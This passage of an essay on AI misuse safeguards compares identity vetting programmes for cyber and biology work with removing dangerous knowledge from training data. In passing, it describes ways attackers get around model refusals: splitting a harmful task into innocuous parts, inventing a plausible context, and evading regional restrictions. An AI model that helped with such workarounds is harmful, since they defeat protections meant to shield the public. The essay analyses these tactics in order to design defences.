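A provider that can't tell a laboratory from an attacker by their questions can check who is asking. Wybitul points out that a provider could start with the questions it already refuses. Honest users would lose nothing, because they could complete the check or accept the refusal as before. Extending the checks to questions that models now answer would inconvenience honest users, but it would also obstruct someone who splits up a harmful task, because each sensitive part would require credentials. Wybitul estimates that an ordinary identity check costs under $2 per person. The check also leaves a record for later investigations.

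Developers expanded such programmes in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models could do towards verifying who could use the most sensitive capabilities. In May, OpenAI showed how its models respond to a request for a proof of concept for a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the proof of concept but declined to try it on a live system, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber did.

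OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The programme therefore changes how readily the model complies with requests from different groups of users, which is possible only because the model still has the capability.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of access since October 2026. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a similar scheme for biology.

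| Programme | Who can apply | What approval allows | Some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber security | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, checking flaws and testing repairs, with further approval for authorised attacks | Internal use, on systems the user owns or has permission to test |
| Anthropic, cyber security | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Security work with less blocking | Anthropic normally retains data to look for misuse |
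| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Work on vaccines, diagnostics and public health, among other uses | Controls on insider risk, and notice of unauthorised access within 24 hours |

*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate OpenAI programme that offers vetted partners advanced models for defence against biological threats. Approved users still face limits. Anthropic, for example, bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks in all its cyber tiers and warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

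### Fairness, privacy and leaks

Vetting favours established organisations. An independent security researcher can't get access to Anthropic's two higher tiers, and an individual biologist can't join OpenAI's biology programme. OpenAI asks whether applicants have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, which a small laboratory may not have.

Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. This is sensible, but it can exclude an honest laboratory because of its government. Researchers who study a disease found mainly in their own region could be the least likely to get approval despite having the strongest reason to ask. Anthropic reviews each new organisation for its highest tier together with the US government, so approval of foreign applicants depends partly on American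 policy.

Another objection is that vetting ties real names to sensitive questions. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends logging systems that protect privacy. Anthropic retains data by default but exempts some organisations, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in systems they control. OpenAI's approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention. For a security team, the records can be dangerous because they may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

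Approved users might also pass on what they learn, or lose control of their accounts. Suppose each user has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a leak this way. Among 75 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 7 per cent, while 10,000 users would cause about ten leaks a year on average. Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 approved users in its middle tier and 25 in its highest, but the total grows with every organisation it admits. Anthropic and OpenAI are also tightening login security, and OpenAI forbids customers to resell access.

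Credentials don't show what a person intends to do. An identity check might have kept out the scientists in Anthropic's September report, who had evaded the company's regional restrictions. But if they had applied openly from a permitted country, their qualifications would have counted in their favour. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the physician Céline Gounder also notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist.

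### Which safeguard should come first

The case for removal is strongest with open-weight models. With hosted models, refusals backed by classifiers and vetting can be safer than filtering and still keep the knowledge available to laboratories. Siddiqui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their position paper. They would rely on safeguards around the running system to catch harmful answers that a model assembles from harmless knowledge.

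Their main argument is that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. An explanation appropriate in a classroom may not be appropriate elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by inventing a suitable context. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context, such as a ban on detailed guidance for making human pathogens deadlier.

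Siddiqui and colleagues defend these limits as a backstop in case alignment fails, in response to the objection that a perfectly aligned model would not need them. They also address the objection that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with other knowledge to remove. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the knowledge harder to get would still stop most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

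Their proposal works best for requests that hardly any honest user needs a public chatbot to answer. It works less well in cyber security, where the same proof of concept can be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the system. A limit that ignored ownership would block people fixing a system as well as people attacking it. Unless the developer enforces the limit by removing knowledge, some part of the AI system must recognise which requests the limit covers, so the safeguard still depends on capability.

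BioTIER proposes different limits for different topics in biology. It would leave a narrow set of catastrophic topics out of training data and have models refuse general users who ask about them. Verified scientists could ask about a wider set of dual-use topics, and everyone could ask about the rest of biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, such as scanners that catch phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. They make an exception for content that is harmful in itself, including child sexual abuse material. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. The safety gap supports this reply for open-weight models. Outside defences such as DNA screening still apply to people who use these models, but the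 developer can influence that use only through what it put into the weights.

Removal and refusal can also be combined. If Model B refused 98 per cent of harmful requests, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.067 × 0.02, or about 0.0013, roughly a ninth of A's. Filtering a hosted model's training data, however, would undermine vetted access, because the model could not provide the filtered knowledge even to a vetted vaccine laboratory. The provider would need a second model for vetted users, or a module that it could switch on for them, as in GRAM. OpenAI already filters training data for its open-weight model, while offering vetted access to its hosted models for biological research.
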